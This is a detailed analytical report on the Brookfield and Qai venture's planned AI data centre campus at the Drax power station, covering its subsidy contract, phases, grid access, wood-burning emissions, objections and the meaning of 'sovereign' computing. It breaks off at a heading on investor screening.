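The office could still help the venture indirectly. Most of the cost of an AI data centre is likely to be borrowed, and a lending team near QIA could arrange such loans or raise money for them. 簡 took Brookfield's decision to focus the new office on credit as a sign of how important financing is to its regional strategy. A simpler explanation is that investment firms open offices where their clients are. BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners also opened an office in Doha after QIA hinted that it would return to large deals, and at least four other firms have set up in Abu Dhabi.

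Brookfield has other state partners in the region. In July 2026 it raised about $2 billion for a Middle Eastern fund from Saudi Arabia's PIF and other institutions, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Brookfield Raises $2 Billion in PIF-Anchored Middle East-Focused Fund* (2026) reported. The fund draws on Brookfield's offices in Riyadh and buys companies, or stakes in them, in industries from finance to healthcare. The sum is a tenth of the amount announced for the venture with Qai, but it is firmer because Brookfield announced it after a first group of investors had signed up.

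The memorandum of November 2026 is between the parent organisations, and neither Qai nor the joint venture is a party to it. Mohammed Al-Sowaidi signed it for QIA and Bruce Flatt for Brookfield Corporation, according to The Peninsula's *QIA, Brookfield Corporation announce initiative to explore investments in critical industries* (2026). A memorandum of understanding normally records the signatories' intentions and leaves any purchase to a later contract. This one is about "exploring" investments, so it commits QIA and Brookfield only to look at deals together.

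Such documents have some value because they signal to staff at both organisations that their chief executives want deals, and make it a little embarrassing to produce none. The relationship was evidently still good in the month of the Drax announcement. "Critical industries" is broad enough to include data centres, power stations and mines, so a later investment under the memorandum need not involve AI. It would be wrong to count it as part of the venture's record or as further money for Drax.

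### Where Drax ranks among Brookfield's sites

Drax is the venture's only named project, but Brookfield has larger and more advanced AI sites outside the venture. The largest with public figures is at Paducah in western Kentucky. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced that Brookfield would develop and operate a data centre campus on federal land there.

| Site | Planned capacity | Target date | Qatari investor named |
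|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | 2031 | None |
| Sejong, South Korea | 200 MW, up from 55 MW | 2028 | None |
| Drax, first phase | Up to 100 MW | Early 2028 | Qai, through the venture |
| Drax, whole campus | More than 1 GW | None given | Qai, through the venture |

Paducah and Drax are both old energy sites with spare land and strong grid connections. Supplying electricity is easier at Drax, which already has a power station. At Paducah, the energy company NextEra plans to build 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, and the Kentucky regulator still has to approve the agreement to supply the campus with power.

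The whole Drax campus would have more than half the capacity of Paducah, and its first phase about one-eighteenth. The campus looks much smaller when the sites are compared by investment. The Department of Energy puts the investment at Paducah at more than $100 billion, or at least $55 million per megawatt, which is about twice the figure for the Drax campus. New power plants explain some of the difference, but even if NextEra spent as much as $10 billion on them, the rest of Paducah would still cost $50 million per megawatt. Capacity is the better basis for ranking the sites because the two investment totals probably count different things. Paducah's may include more expensive chips, for example, or replacements for the first set.

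The Paducah total is also as large as the target for Brookfield's entire AI programme, so Brookfield cannot be planning to pay for all of Paducah from that programme and still build in Britain, France and Sweden. It must expect tenants or other investors to provide much of the money, most likely by buying the chips. The same may be true of the later phases at Drax.

Sejong is closer in size to Drax's first phase. NAVER and Nvidia plan to expand an AI installation at NAVER's data centre there from 55 MW to 200 MW by 2028, and Brookfield plans to invest alongside Nvidia, according to Brookfield. NAVER runs its own cloud business and intends to reserve part of the new capacity for young AI companies. The expansion would add 145 MW, about one and a half times the capacity of Drax's first phase, in roughly the same time. The Sejong site already has an experienced operator, while the Drax project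 has to start from nothing and find a customer.

No Qatari investor is among the named partners at Paducah or Sejong. This does not rule out Qatari money in either project, because Brookfield's clients include sovereign wealth funds, and a client's money can reach a project through a general fund without any announcement. But there is no evidence that the venture with Qai is involved in either, and by December 2026 Drax was the only site outside Qatar that the partners had linked to the venture.

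Qai therefore depends on Drax more than Brookfield does. A customer who needs a lot of computing and does not mind where it is could sign with Brookfield in Kentucky, Yorkshire or, later, France. Brookfield would earn something in each case, but Qai would gain only if the customer chose Yorkshire, and it relies on a Brookfield company to make that sale.

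## The Drax agreement and the year that led to it, November 2025 to November 2026

Drax needed a data centre at least as much as Qai needed a project abroad. Its power station depends on subsidies for burning wood, which end on 31 March 2027. The government has agreed to replace them for only four years, at about half the level. A data centre could buy the electricity that Drax will no longer be subsidised to produce, but Drax could not afford to build one alone.

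### The subsidy contract

In November 2025 Drax signed a new Contract for Difference (CfD) with the Low Carbon Contracts Company (LCCC), a government body that manages these contracts. A CfD is a subsidy contract that tops up a generator's income when electricity sells for less than an agreed "strike price" and takes money back when it sells for more. Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD contract agreement* (2025) gives the strike price as £109.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 prices, or about £151 in 2023–24 prices. Drax's sales for 2026 outside its existing CfD averaged much less, about £85 per megawatt-hour, according to its *Trading Update* (2026).

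The new contract rewards Drax for running when the country is short of power. LCCC calculates the top-up from a price fixed ahead of each season, regardless of what Drax earns on the day. If the seasonal price were £85, the top-up would be £66. Drax would then receive £196 in total for power sold at £130 on a windless winter evening, but only £86 for power sold at £20 on a windy afternoon, when it might do better to save its fuel.

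The contract also limits how much electricity earns the top-up. Pocklington (2025), then the energy department's most senior civil servant, set out the draft terms for Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and Drax says the final terms are much the same. The station has four 645 MW generating units, and the subsidy covers at most 27 per cent of what they could produce by running at full power all year, or about 6 terawatt-hours (TWh, or millions of megawatt-hours). Argus Media put the supported output at 43–52 per cent of what Drax had generated from wood in recent years. Drax may generate more without the top-up, but doing so would usually be profitable only when electricity prices are high.

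Pocklington expected the new terms to halve Drax's subsidy. The Guardian put the present support at roughly £2 million a day, so Drax would lose about £365 million a year (Sean, 2026, *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station*). Drax cannot easily make this up through higher profits under the contract, because it must return 30 per cent of any annual profit above £160 million and 60 per cent of any above £210 million. It has no subsidy agreed after March 2031.

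Subsidised generation would use on average only about 700 MW of the station's 2,580 MW. Few other customers could be as useful to the station's owner as a data centre. One that drew a constant 500 MW would need 4.4 TWh a year, nearly three-quarters as much as the contract supports.

Under the contract, Drax can ask between April 2027 and March 2031 to send up to 500 MW to a data centre. The company did not mention this clause when it announced the signing on 5 November 2025, but described it to investors a month later. Drax's *Government support for low-carbon dispatchable generation from 2027* says more loosely that the subsidy "maintains the option of hosting a data centre". Pocklington's summary of the draft does not mention data centres. The negotiators may have added the clause later, or the summary may have left it out.

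### The plan of December 2025

In December 2025 Drax told investors that it was preparing a planning application for a data centre of about 100 MW. It had identified the land and planned to reuse transformers from the station's coal era to bring in power from the grid. Drax said the centre could be running "as soon as 2027". It also hoped to have more than 1 GW of data centre capacity on the site after 2031, powered directly by its own generators.

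Data Centre Review's *Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station* noted at the time that Drax had not yet submitted the application. In September 2026 Drax aimed to submit it "in the coming months", and in November it was still preparing the application. By then the target opening date had moved to early 2028. Drax had found partners in those eleven months but had made little visible progress towards permission to build.

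Drax had expected from the start to need partners. It said in the December update that any decision to build would require commercial structures "including joint ventures". It needed them because the first phase of the data centre is expected to cost £2.5 billion, more than Drax planned to invest in total between 2025 and 2031. The company expected to generate about £3 billion of spare cash in that period, return more than £1 billion of it to shareholders and invest up to £2 billion. By September 2026 it had committed about £500 million to batteries and paid £561 million for Bluefield Solar Income Fund, an owner of solar and wind farms. If both count towards the £2 billion, Drax had less than £1 billion left for everything else it wanted to build.

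Borrowing the difference would have been difficult. The Bluefield purchase had already pushed Drax's debt above its long-term target, and the first phase would cost almost as much as the company's stock market value. Drax's business was also selling electricity, and it had no record of choosing chips or selling computing time.

Drax could in principle have leased the site to a large technology company, which would have supplied the money and the demand. Instead it signed with investors who still have to find a tenant. Perhaps no technology company had offered acceptable terms, or Drax may have preferred partners who would let it keep a larger role, particularly in selling power to the later phases.

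### The Growth Zone bid

While planning the first phase, Drax was also part of a bid for an AI Growth Zone, an area that the government selects for AI data centres and then helps with planning permission and access to power. The government launched the scheme in April 2025 and had announced five zones by October 2026, two of them in England, according to *UK government rejects bid for biomass-powered AI growth zone* (Harrison-Broninski, 2026).

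Data centres in some zones are also due to get cheaper electricity. The government plans to base the discount on the savings made when a large user sets up where the network has trouble carrying power away. *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, gives the maximum discounts for a 500 MW data centre as £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England. The £14 discount would save such a centre about £61 million a year if it ran constantly at full capacity. Drax is in Yorkshire, outside all three areas, so a successful bid might have brought help with planning but no discount.

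The York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority, a regional body with an elected mayor, led the bid in partnership with the University of York. The mayor, David Skaith, said in June 2025 that a zone could lead to "the world's first carbon-negative data centre". He seems to have assumed that Drax would capture carbon dioxide from its chimneys, although the company had no assurance of government support for doing so.

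The bid's failure became public through a student campaign against the university's involvement. In early August 2026 Sarah Thompson, a pro-vice-chancellor, told the campaigners in writing that Drax was "no longer under consideration as a site for the Growth Zone". Harrison-Broninski reported the letter on 7 October and wrote that the government had rejected the bid.

The sentence quoted from the letter gives no reason for the decision, so the two explanations here are guesses. One is the bid's reliance on carbon capture, an obvious weakness because the bid's main environmental claim depended on a subsidy that ministers had not granted. Ministers may also have seen less need to help a site that already had a grid connection.

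The decision was a setback for Drax's plan for a 1.2 GW campus, but the site lost nothing it already had. Brookfield signed less than four weeks after the news broke, so it evidently did not regard Growth Zone status as essential. The government has since offered similar help through a Data Centre Covenant, introduced in its autumn 2026 Budget. Operators get faster and more certain planning and grid access, and in return are expected to help lower electricity bills, invest in local communities, create jobs and meet environmental and security standards. Nexithon Technologies reported that Drax believes its project fits the criteria.

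### What the parties signed

On 3 November 2026 Drax signed what its project page calls "an agreement to develop a strategic partnership" with Brookfield and Radiant. The three companies agreed to work towards a partnership that would build and operate a data centre, but the agreement is not a contract to build one.

On that page, Drax does not name Qai as a partner in the agreement. Qatar's money is to come through the joint venture with Brookfield, so any promise Qai has made to fund Drax is probably in its private agreements with Brookfield. If Qai lost interest, Drax would presumably have to look to Brookfield for the capital.

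Drax is to bring the land, power and planning work, Radiant the design and customers, and the joint venture the capital. Drax and Brookfield also expect to set up a voluntary fund for local communities, in addition to anything the planners require.

Drax probably has the least to lose, because it would still own the land and the connection if the project failed. Its potential gain is harder to judge because the parties have yet to negotiate the commercial agreements. It could charge rent, sell electricity, own part of the data centre or do all three. Each party has to make its own final investment decision, which suggests that Drax also expects to put in some money, perhaps for electrical equipment.

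Drax's shares rose by almost 9 per cent on the day of the news, taking the company's value close to £3 billion, according to Sean. The gain was about £250 million, or just over 1 per cent of the £20 billion in the headlines. Most of the £20 billion would go to chip suppliers and builders, and investors also had to allow for the chance that nobody would spend it.

Five conditions apply to the first phase.

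| Condition | Who has to act | Position on 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning approval | Drax, then the planning authority | Application in preparation, public consultation due to start soon |
| Regulatory and network approvals | Government and the relevant agencies | Still needed; Drax in contact with the grid operator |
| An acceptable tenant | Radiant | None named |
| Commercial agreements | All the parties | Still to be negotiated |
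| Final investment decisions | Each party separately | None taken |

Any party can therefore stop the project, and because the tenant must be "acceptable", they can turn down one with weak credit even if Radiant finds nobody else. A Chinese tenant would also be unacceptable, because American export rules would probably require a licence for the chips.

The opening date looks optimistic. If Drax applied in December 2026 and the planners approved the application within six months, the builders would have about nine months to finish by the end of March 2028. Reusing the connection and cooling equipment would save time. But Radiant is meant to sign up the first customers before construction begins, so delays in finding them could delay the opening even if planning approval came quickly.

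### The three phases

The partners plan to build in three phases as demand grows.

| Phase | Size | Source of power | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 100 MW | The public grid, through Drax | Running from the first quarter of 2028 |
| 2 | 500 MW more, or up to 500 MW in total | Drax's own generators | 2028 to 2031 |
| 3 | Enough to take the campus above 1 GW | Drax's own generators | After 2031 |

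Accounts differ on whether the 500 MW in the second phase is a total or an addition. Drax's project page describes an ambition to "ramp up to 500MW of capacity between 2028 and 2031", which sounds like a total, and Sean also reads it that way. An automated summary of Drax's stock market announcement, *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre* (number 5051B), gives "an additional 500MW". Stan and Nexithon Technologies, who drew on the announcement, also describe the 500 MW as an addition.

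The second reading, which gives the campus 600 MW after two phases, is more likely. A company has to take more care over a stock market announcement than over a web page, and three accounts of the announcement agree. This reading also fits the subsidy contract, because the first 100 MW would come from the grid and the next 500 MW would match the maximum Drax can ask to supply from its generators. The project page leaves some doubt, and the difference between the two readings is worth about £2 billion at Brookfield's estimated cost for the whole campus.

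The second phase is the main change since December 2025, when Drax described a small data centre for 2027 and a very large one after 2031, with nothing definite in between. Bringing direct supply forward would let the station earn money from a data centre while it still had its subsidy contract. It also makes the timetable depend on the government's permission.

Drax stands to gain most from the later phases, so its interests differ from its partners'. The first phase, the only one for which Brookfield has given a separate cost, would take its electricity from the grid and so would not help keep the station's generators running after 2031. Drax's chief executive, Will Gardiner, told Bloomberg that phases two and three would secure the station's place in the energy system "for another 50 years", Stan reported. JPMorgan analysts also thought the announcement could raise expectations that the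 station would outlast its subsidy.

### Permission to supply the data centre directly

In the second phase, Drax would send electricity from its generators to the data centre without using the public grid. The industry calls this behind-the-meter supply. It normally spares the customer some network charges, and it gives the generator a buyer under a long-term contract.

Drax needs both the government and LCCC to agree before it can start doing this in April 2027. They must consider value for money for consumers, energy security and sustainability, any of which could cause difficulty.

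Consumers pay for the subsidy, so the government will not want them to support electricity that a private customer is buying. It could agree to exclude the data centre's electricity from the 6 TWh that earns the top-up. It might also insist that income from the data centre counts towards the profits that Drax must share. In that case, if the station was already making a profit of £210 million a year and the data centre added £50 million, Drax would return £30 million of that. The draft terms that Pocklington summarised do not settle this.

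Energy security is a harder problem, because the government designed the contract to turn a station that ran most of the time into one that runs when the country needs it. The cap on subsidised output is 38 per cent of full capacity in winter and 16 per cent in summer. Drax must also prove every winter that all four units can reach full power. A data centre needs as much electricity in July as in January, so one unit would have to run almost continuously. On the coldest evening of the year, the station would have about 2,080 MW for everyone else instead of 2,580 MW.

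Drax can reasonably reply that a 500 MW data centre anywhere else in Britain would take just as much from the national supply on that evening, and that at Drax the power station is at least next door. This reply is weaker if the data centre would otherwise not be built, or would be built with new generation of its own.

Sustainability depends mainly on the wood the station burns. Supplying 500 MW constantly would take more than 70 per cent more fuel than the subsidised output does, and burning it would increase carbon dioxide emissions from a station that is already a very large emitter. In September 2026 Drax said it had contracted substantially all the fuel it needed from outside suppliers during the subsidy contract, but did not say whether this included any for a data centre.

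The clause expires with the contract in March 2031. Drax would then no longer need LCCC's permission under the clause, but it would still need other consents. It would also have no top-up unless the government agreed a new one, so the data centre's payments would have to cover the full cost of making electricity from wood.

As a rough guide, the electricity for one megawatt of data centre would cost £1.3 million a year at the strike price of £151 per megawatt-hour, compared with about £750,000 at £85, the average price of Drax's 2026 sales. The true gap could be smaller, because a station that runs all year can spread its fixed costs over more electricity than one that runs a quarter of the time, and because a customer on the grid pays network charges on top of the market price.

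An AI company might still accept the higher electricity price. If its chips cost £3 million a year per megawatt, they cost several times more than the extra £580,000 or so for electricity. A tenant facing a wait of years for a grid connection elsewhere might therefore prefer expensive power at Drax. Once connections become easier to get, tenants would have much less reason to pay the difference, which is a serious risk for a station whose owner hopes to run it for another 50 years.

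### What the £2.5 billion covers

The first phase's £25 million per megawatt assumes that the partners build the full 100 MW. A smaller phase would probably cost more per megawatt, because some costs, such as the grid connection work, don't fall with the size of the building. The later phases would cost at least £17.5 billion for 900 MW or more, or about £19 million per megawatt if the campus is exactly 1 GW. Some of the difference may be because the first phase's cost includes roads, cables and cooling that the later phases also use.

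The estimate very probably includes chips, as Sean also assumes. At the price of Humain's planned data centre in Riyadh, a 100 MW building would cost about £750 million, leaving about £1.75 billion for chips, servers and networking. On those figures, the owners would need only about 30 per cent of the total if the tenant supplied its own equipment.

The estimate covers the cost of the whole phase, so it also includes any part the owners fund by borrowing. Neither the amount of borrowing nor Qai's share is public.

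The venture's $20 billion could be the value of everything it intends to own, including what it buys with borrowed money, or only the owners' money. The comparison with the cost of the Drax project depends on which is meant. The last column of the table assumes that the venture borrows 70 per cent of each project's cost.

| | Cost | Share of the $20bn if it includes debt | Share of the $20bn if it is all equity |
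|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | £2.5bn ($3.35bn) | 17% | 5% |
| Whole campus | £20bn ($26.8bn) | 134% | 40% |

If the venture's headline figure includes debt, the venture could not pay for the campus even if it built nothing in Qatar. If the figure is equity alone, the venture could pay for the campus and have $12 billion of equity left. The first reading is more likely, because including debt makes the total larger and partners like to announce large totals.

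The first phase would fit easily on either reading. If Qatar were an equal partner and debt covered 50 to 70 per cent of the cost, Qatar would pay about as much as the £500 million QIA put into Severn Trent.

### What the grid connection is worth

The government thinks Britain needs at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centres by 2030, about an eighth of the data centre capacity already waiting for a grid connection. Many of the projects in the queue will presumably never be built, but they delay the serious ones. In October 2026, Microsoft was reported to have given up plans to be the main tenant of a data centre that Nscale, a British company, is developing near London, because of delays in connecting it to the grid. Sean cites CNBC for this. Radiant needs a customer of that size, and Drax claims not to have such delays.

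Drax has about 1.4 GW more grid access than its present generators can use, but a data centre could not necessarily draw that much from the grid straight away. The connection exists to carry power out of Yorkshire. The same lines and transformers can often bring power in too, but the grid operator has to be sure that the network can deliver the electricity at the busiest times. The first phase therefore still needs network approval, even though the cables are already there.

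Even so, a head start can be valuable. Suppose a 100 MW data centre would earn its owners £95 million a year after running costs and interest. If Drax's connection let them open three years before a rival site, they would earn £285 million before the rival earned anything. They might also sign long contracts with customers who would otherwise have gone to the rival. The owners could pay Drax a large part of that £285 million and still be better off.

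The advantage exists only if there is a tenant, but the connection makes the building easier to let, which reduces the risk that most worries lenders.

Phase one needs permission to import 100 MW, a small fraction of the 4 GW. In the later phases, if the station's own generators supplied the data centre, it would draw little from the grid, and the connection would serve mainly as a backup and a way to sell surplus electricity. The generators and the right to use them therefore matter more for the rest of the campus than the size of the connection.

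The advantage could also shrink over time. The government is considering further changes to how large users connect, according to CMS, and if it removed speculative projects from the queue, serious developers elsewhere would wait less. Such rules can change quickly. According to Nexithon Technologies, PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, closed a fast track for data centres one day after Voltus, an energy company, raised $225 million. Drax's position is safer because it already has its connection, but the premium it can charge depends on others still having to wait for theirs.

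## Objections, replies and official checks since the announcement, November and December 2026

Drax shares rose within hours of the Drax announcement. On the morning of 3 November they were up 8.5 per cent, the largest gain in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, according to a German report, *DRAX GROUP plant KI-Rechenzentrum am Pelletkraftwerk* (2026). BFM Bourse's *Drax s'envole à Londres* gave the share price that day as 868.50 pence. The index as a whole was falling, so the wider market does not explain the rise.

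Until then, investors had valued Drax mostly on a subsidy that ends in March 2031, Nexithon Technologies reported. The agreement gave them a reason to expect income from the power station after that date, and JPMorgan's analysts read it the same way. But the gain of about £250 million in Drax's market value is less than the roughly £365 million a year that Drax will lose when its subsidy halves in 2027. Investors had also known that Drax wanted a data centre since at least June 2025, when the Growth Zone bid became public, so the main news was that it had found partners. If a finished campus would add £1 billion to Drax's value, for example, a rise of £250 million would mean that investors thought the agreement had made completion 25 percentage points more likely.

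The Qatari newspaper Al-Sharq reported on 18 November that several British ministers and officials had praised the project, which it presented as a strategic partnership between Qatar and Britain. But Drax signed its agreement with Brookfield and Radiant, and neither state is a party to it. Ministers have some reason to be careful with their praise, because the government will have to decide whether Drax may supply the data centre directly. It may also have to decide whether the Qatari stake is a security concern.

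### Planning, jobs and the search for a tenant

By early December Radiant had not announced a tenant. This was not yet a bad sign, because a month is a short time to find a tenant for a 100 MW data centre. Drax had not announced a planning application, but had said that a public consultation would begin shortly.

Drax can seek planning permission in two ways, both described in *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), which was written for members of parliament. It can apply to the local authority, which must give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres, or it can opt into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure, under which a minister decides. The government published draft criteria for those ministerial decisions on 28 October and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's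 *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026). The local route looks more likely for the first phase, because the national one usually takes more than a year and Drax wants to open in early 2028. The national route might suit the later phases better, because they are much larger and more controversial.

The government's new Data Centre Covenant could help Drax's rivals as well as Drax. It will let developers of "exceptionally strategic" projects generate their own power on site, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. Drax's main selling point is that its customers would not have to wait, but a rival that bought turbines could make much the same offer.

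The project's effect on employment also depends on the later phases. Drax's chief executive, Will Gardiner, said the project could "protect hundreds of jobs". Data centres employ few people. Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus planned at Blyth in Northumberland should create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. At that rate, the first phase at Drax would create about 100 jobs and the whole campus about 800. Most of the jobs Gardiner wants to protect must therefore be at the power station, and they depend on the station continuing to burn wood after 2031, which environmental groups oppose.

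### How much wood the campus would burn

The Stop Burning Trees Coalition, an alliance of groups opposed to burning wood in power stations, is now using an online letter-writing campaign, Action Network's *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre*, to ask the leaders of investors Brookfield, Radiant and Qai to withdraw. The campaign cites an analysis by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, which estimated that the project would need 4.9 million tonnes of wood a year and add emissions of 8.6 million tonnes of carbon. The second figure must refer to carbon dioxide, since 4.9 million tonnes of wood cannot contain 8.6 million tonnes of carbon.

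The coalition does not give the assumptions behind these results, but the results can be checked against Drax's subsidy contract. The contract supports about 6 TWh of electricity a year, which will take around 3.2 million tonnes of pellets, according to *Drax report 2026* (2026) by Biofuelwatch, a British group that campaigns against burning wood for energy. At that rate, 4.9 million tonnes would produce about 9.3 TWh, enough to supply 1,070 MW continuously. The NRDC figures therefore fit a finished campus that runs at full power all year on wood alone.

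The table uses the same fuel rate and the NRDC's ratio of carbon dioxide to wood for each phase. The 2025 figures are Biofuelwatch's.

| | Wood burned per year | Carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole station in 2025 | Over 7m tonnes | 14m tonnes |
| Subsidised output from April 2027 | 3.2m tonnes | 5.6m tonnes |
| First phase, 100 MW from the grid | None directly | None directly |
| Second phase, 500 MW from the station | 2.3m tonnes | 4.0m tonnes |
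| Campus drawing 1 GW from the station | 4.6m tonnes | 8.1m tonnes |
| NRDC figures cited by the coalition | 4.9m tonnes | 8.6m tonnes |

The coalition's numbers are about right, though probably a little high, for the campus that Drax hopes to have after 2031, but they do not apply to the first phase. Data centres seldom run at full power continuously, and at an average of 80 per cent, a 1 GW campus would need 3.7 million tonnes of wood.

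How much of the wood is "additional" depends on what the station would burn without a data centre. Between 2028 and 2031, the subsidised output and the second phase would together use about 5.5 million tonnes a year, less than the station burned in 2025. Drax could fairly say that its emissions would be lower than they are now. The relevant comparison for a minister deciding whether to allow direct supply, however, is with the subsidy contract alone, under which emissions would be much lower.

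After 2031 the difference could be larger still. Green Alliance (2025), an environmental think tank, argued that a promise to end power generation from biomass plants without carbon capture in 2031 would be "meaningless" if Drax could power a data centre, probably for at least a decade. If the station would otherwise close, all the biomass it burned for the data centre would be additional.

The first phase would still cause some emissions through the grid. A 100 MW data centre running constantly would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If all of that came from gas power stations, at roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 350,000 tonnes, or 4 per cent of the NRDC figure. However, the government's science department estimated that 11.2 GW of AI computing would emit at most 142,000 tonnes a year by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres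 could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*. A 100 MW share of that would be less than 1,300 tonnes. The government's estimate depends on clean power growing as fast as demand, and Carbon Brief points out that data centres could prolong the use of gas if it does not.

### Why the official figure is zero

Britain's official accounts treat electricity from Drax's wood as carbon neutral. Under United Nations rules, a country records the carbon in a tree as a change in its forests when the tree is felled, so counting it again when the wood is burned would record it twice. Drax's pellets come largely from North America, which means the carbon is recorded mostly in other countries' accounts. Harrison-Broninski calls this a loophole. The rule is a reasonable way to count emissions worldwide, provided that the countries with the forests count properly, but it does not show whether burning wood is good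 for the climate.

Drax and other companies in the industry also rely on the claim that new trees will eventually take up the carbon the old ones released. Critics object mainly to the delay. In a 2021 letter quoted in Biofuelwatch's *Open Letter to Data Centre Operators and Investors*, 500 scientists described a "carbon debt" that grows as loggers cut more trees to keep the power stations running. They expected wood burning to increase warming "for decades to centuries".

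If every felled area grew back completely, at a steady rate, over 50 years, a campus that released 8.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would build up a carbon debt of about 215 million tonnes by the end of those 50 years. Regrowth from earlier harvests would not match each year's emissions until then. Gardiner hopes the data centre will keep the station going for another 50 years, so on these assumptions the debt would keep growing throughout that time.

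According to Biofuelwatch's *Drax and Data Centres* (2026), Drax describes its wood as residual, meaning left over from other uses of the forest. If that is accurate, Drax has a good reply, because sawdust and small branches would rot or burn within a few years anyway, so using them for electricity adds little carbon to the air in the long run. The same reasoning does not apply to mature trees felled for electricity.

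Much of the argument is therefore about where the wood comes from. The BBC's *Panorama* reported in 2022 that some of it came from environmentally important forests in Canada, and the BBC reported in 2024 that Drax's power station was still using wood from rare forests. Drax denied wrongdoing after the first report, according to Data Centre Review. A data centre would make sourcing harder, because Drax would have to find millions of tonnes of genuine leftover wood every year to supply customers who need power in all seasons.

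On its page about the project, Drax argues for it on the grounds of jobs, investment, energy security and speed, and doesn't discuss the carbon from its wood. That may persuade a government that wants data centres quickly, but a technology company with its own climate targets would probably want more. Under the official accounting, such a tenant could report its electricity as carbon neutral, but it would also be paying to keep Britain's largest emitter open.

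### Who might listen to the objectors

Opposition was well organised before November. Byline Times' *Keir Starmer’s Government Allows UK’s Biggest Polluter to Power AI* (2026) reported in May that MPs from the three main parties objected to the data centre at Drax. Sir Roger Gale, a Conservative, accused Drax of "sleight of hand" for describing its energy as clean. In August, 106 organisations wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and to Jonathan Reynolds, asking them not to support the data centre. Biofuelwatch's *OPEN LETTER* (2026) records that 30 of the signatories had joined since the first version of the letter in July 2025.

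The coalition claims some credit for the failure of Drax's Growth Zone bid. It may be right, but the government has not publicly explained its decision. Campaigners can embarrass some of the coalition's new targets more easily than others. Qai answers to the Qatari state, which has little reason to worry about letters on American forests. Brookfield manages money for pension funds, some of which have climate policies, and the coalition quotes Brookfield's own commitment to limit its effect on the environment. The future tenant may be the most sensitive to pressure, because it will have a brand to protect and can choose another site.

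Campaigners could also delay the project in court. Biofuelwatch says it is working with legal advisers and will oppose planning applications. Even an unsuccessful challenge could take months, and the plan to open in early 2028 allows little time for delays.

### What "sovereign" computing would mean

Drax says the data centre would "strengthen the UK's sovereign AI capability". The money would come from a Qatari state company and a New York asset manager, so whether the claim is true depends on the definition of "sovereign", which British politicians have not settled.

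In a debate on 10 March 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, quoted a very loose definition of digital sovereignty as an organisation's capacity to make informed choices about its digital future. She pointed out that choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre would then count as digital sovereignty (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another member of the committee proposed in the same debate that sovereign technology was something "a foreign power could not switch off" (Westminster Brief, *Technology sovereignty*). *Tech sovereignty*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes infrastructure that is operated, located and governed entirely within one jurisdiction. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Hugh Milward, a witness at another committee, said that even leading AI experts used the word "sovereignty" differently.

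It is easier to judge the claim by asking separately who controls each part of a data centre.

| Question | Answer at Drax | What Britain would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the machines? | North Yorkshire | Building work, some permanent jobs, local taxes and physical access |
| Who owns them? | The joint venture, though the tenant might own the chips | Very little, since the profits belong mostly to foreign investors |
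| Who operates them? | Probably Radiant, perhaps with Drax and Brookfield | Skilled staff and daily control by a company based in Britain |
| Who rents them? | Nobody yet | Possibly a great deal, if British users get the computing |
| Whose law applies? | British law, though American law may also reach some of the companies | Courts and regulators with power over the site |

Locating the data centre in Britain has some value, because British courts could enforce an order against a building in Yorkshire much more easily than against one in Doha or Kentucky. Parliament could also pass an emergency law to take control of the Yorkshire building. The government has treated data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024. Britain has about 2 GW of data centre capacity and expects to need around 6 GW by 2030, so the first phase would add 5 per cent to the present total and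 close 2.5 per cent of the gap.

Ownership gives Qatar limited power. An investor who switched off a working data centre would break its contract with the tenant and lose its own income. A more realistic danger is that the owners stop paying for new equipment. If the chips last about five years, a data centre whose owners refuse to replace them will soon be left with slow computers. Brookfield or a British owner that ran out of money could also stop paying for replacements.

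The operator has more immediate control, because its staff can stop the machines and may be able to see what customers do on them. Radiant has its headquarters in Britain, which counts in the project's favour, but its owner is based in New York. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities request data held anywhere in the world by a provider under American jurisdiction, and they have no legal duty to tell the customer. The House of Lords Library takes this account of the act from Civo, a British cloud company that would benefit if customers avoided its American rivals. Lawyers could dispute whether the act covers Radiant because of its parent, but it would clearly cover an American cloud company that rented the building. The US government is therefore a more plausible threat to customers' confidential data than the Qatari government.

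Whether the project gives Britain any AI capability of its own would depend mostly on the tenant. An American company could rent the whole building to serve users around the world, which would leave Britain with little beyond hosting it. With the same Qatari stake, the British government could instead rent half the building for ten years and give the computing to universities and hospitals, or take it over for urgent work in a crisis.

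Price could push the project towards customers with a specific need for British computing, such as public bodies and banks. Powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, according to Social Market Foundation research that Clark and colleagues cite. Companies that don't mind where their computing happens therefore have a strong reason to go to America. Customers who need it done in Britain have to pay the British price, and the word "sovereign" is partly a sales pitch to them.

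The policy debate has so far paid more attention to location and ownership, which are easier to observe. *Mapping the UK's data centres build out* (2026), from the trade policy research centre CITP, links both to Britain's approach to foreign investment. It finds that most British data centres are in England and that large sites hold much of the capacity. This concentration makes the operator of each large site more important.

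The later phases at Drax would add a dependence on foreign fuel. Harrison-Broninski notes that the station has four domes, each holding 80,000 tonnes of pellets. If the domes were full and the station supplied only the data centre, the pellets would last about seven weeks at 500 MW and less than four at 1 GW. The data centre could then draw on the grid, if the grid had enough power to spare. The MP's test of whether a foreign power could switch the system off would have to cover the pellets as well as the chips and software. Most other British power stations have the same weakness to some extent, since Britain also imports gas and uranium.

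### How Britain screens investors

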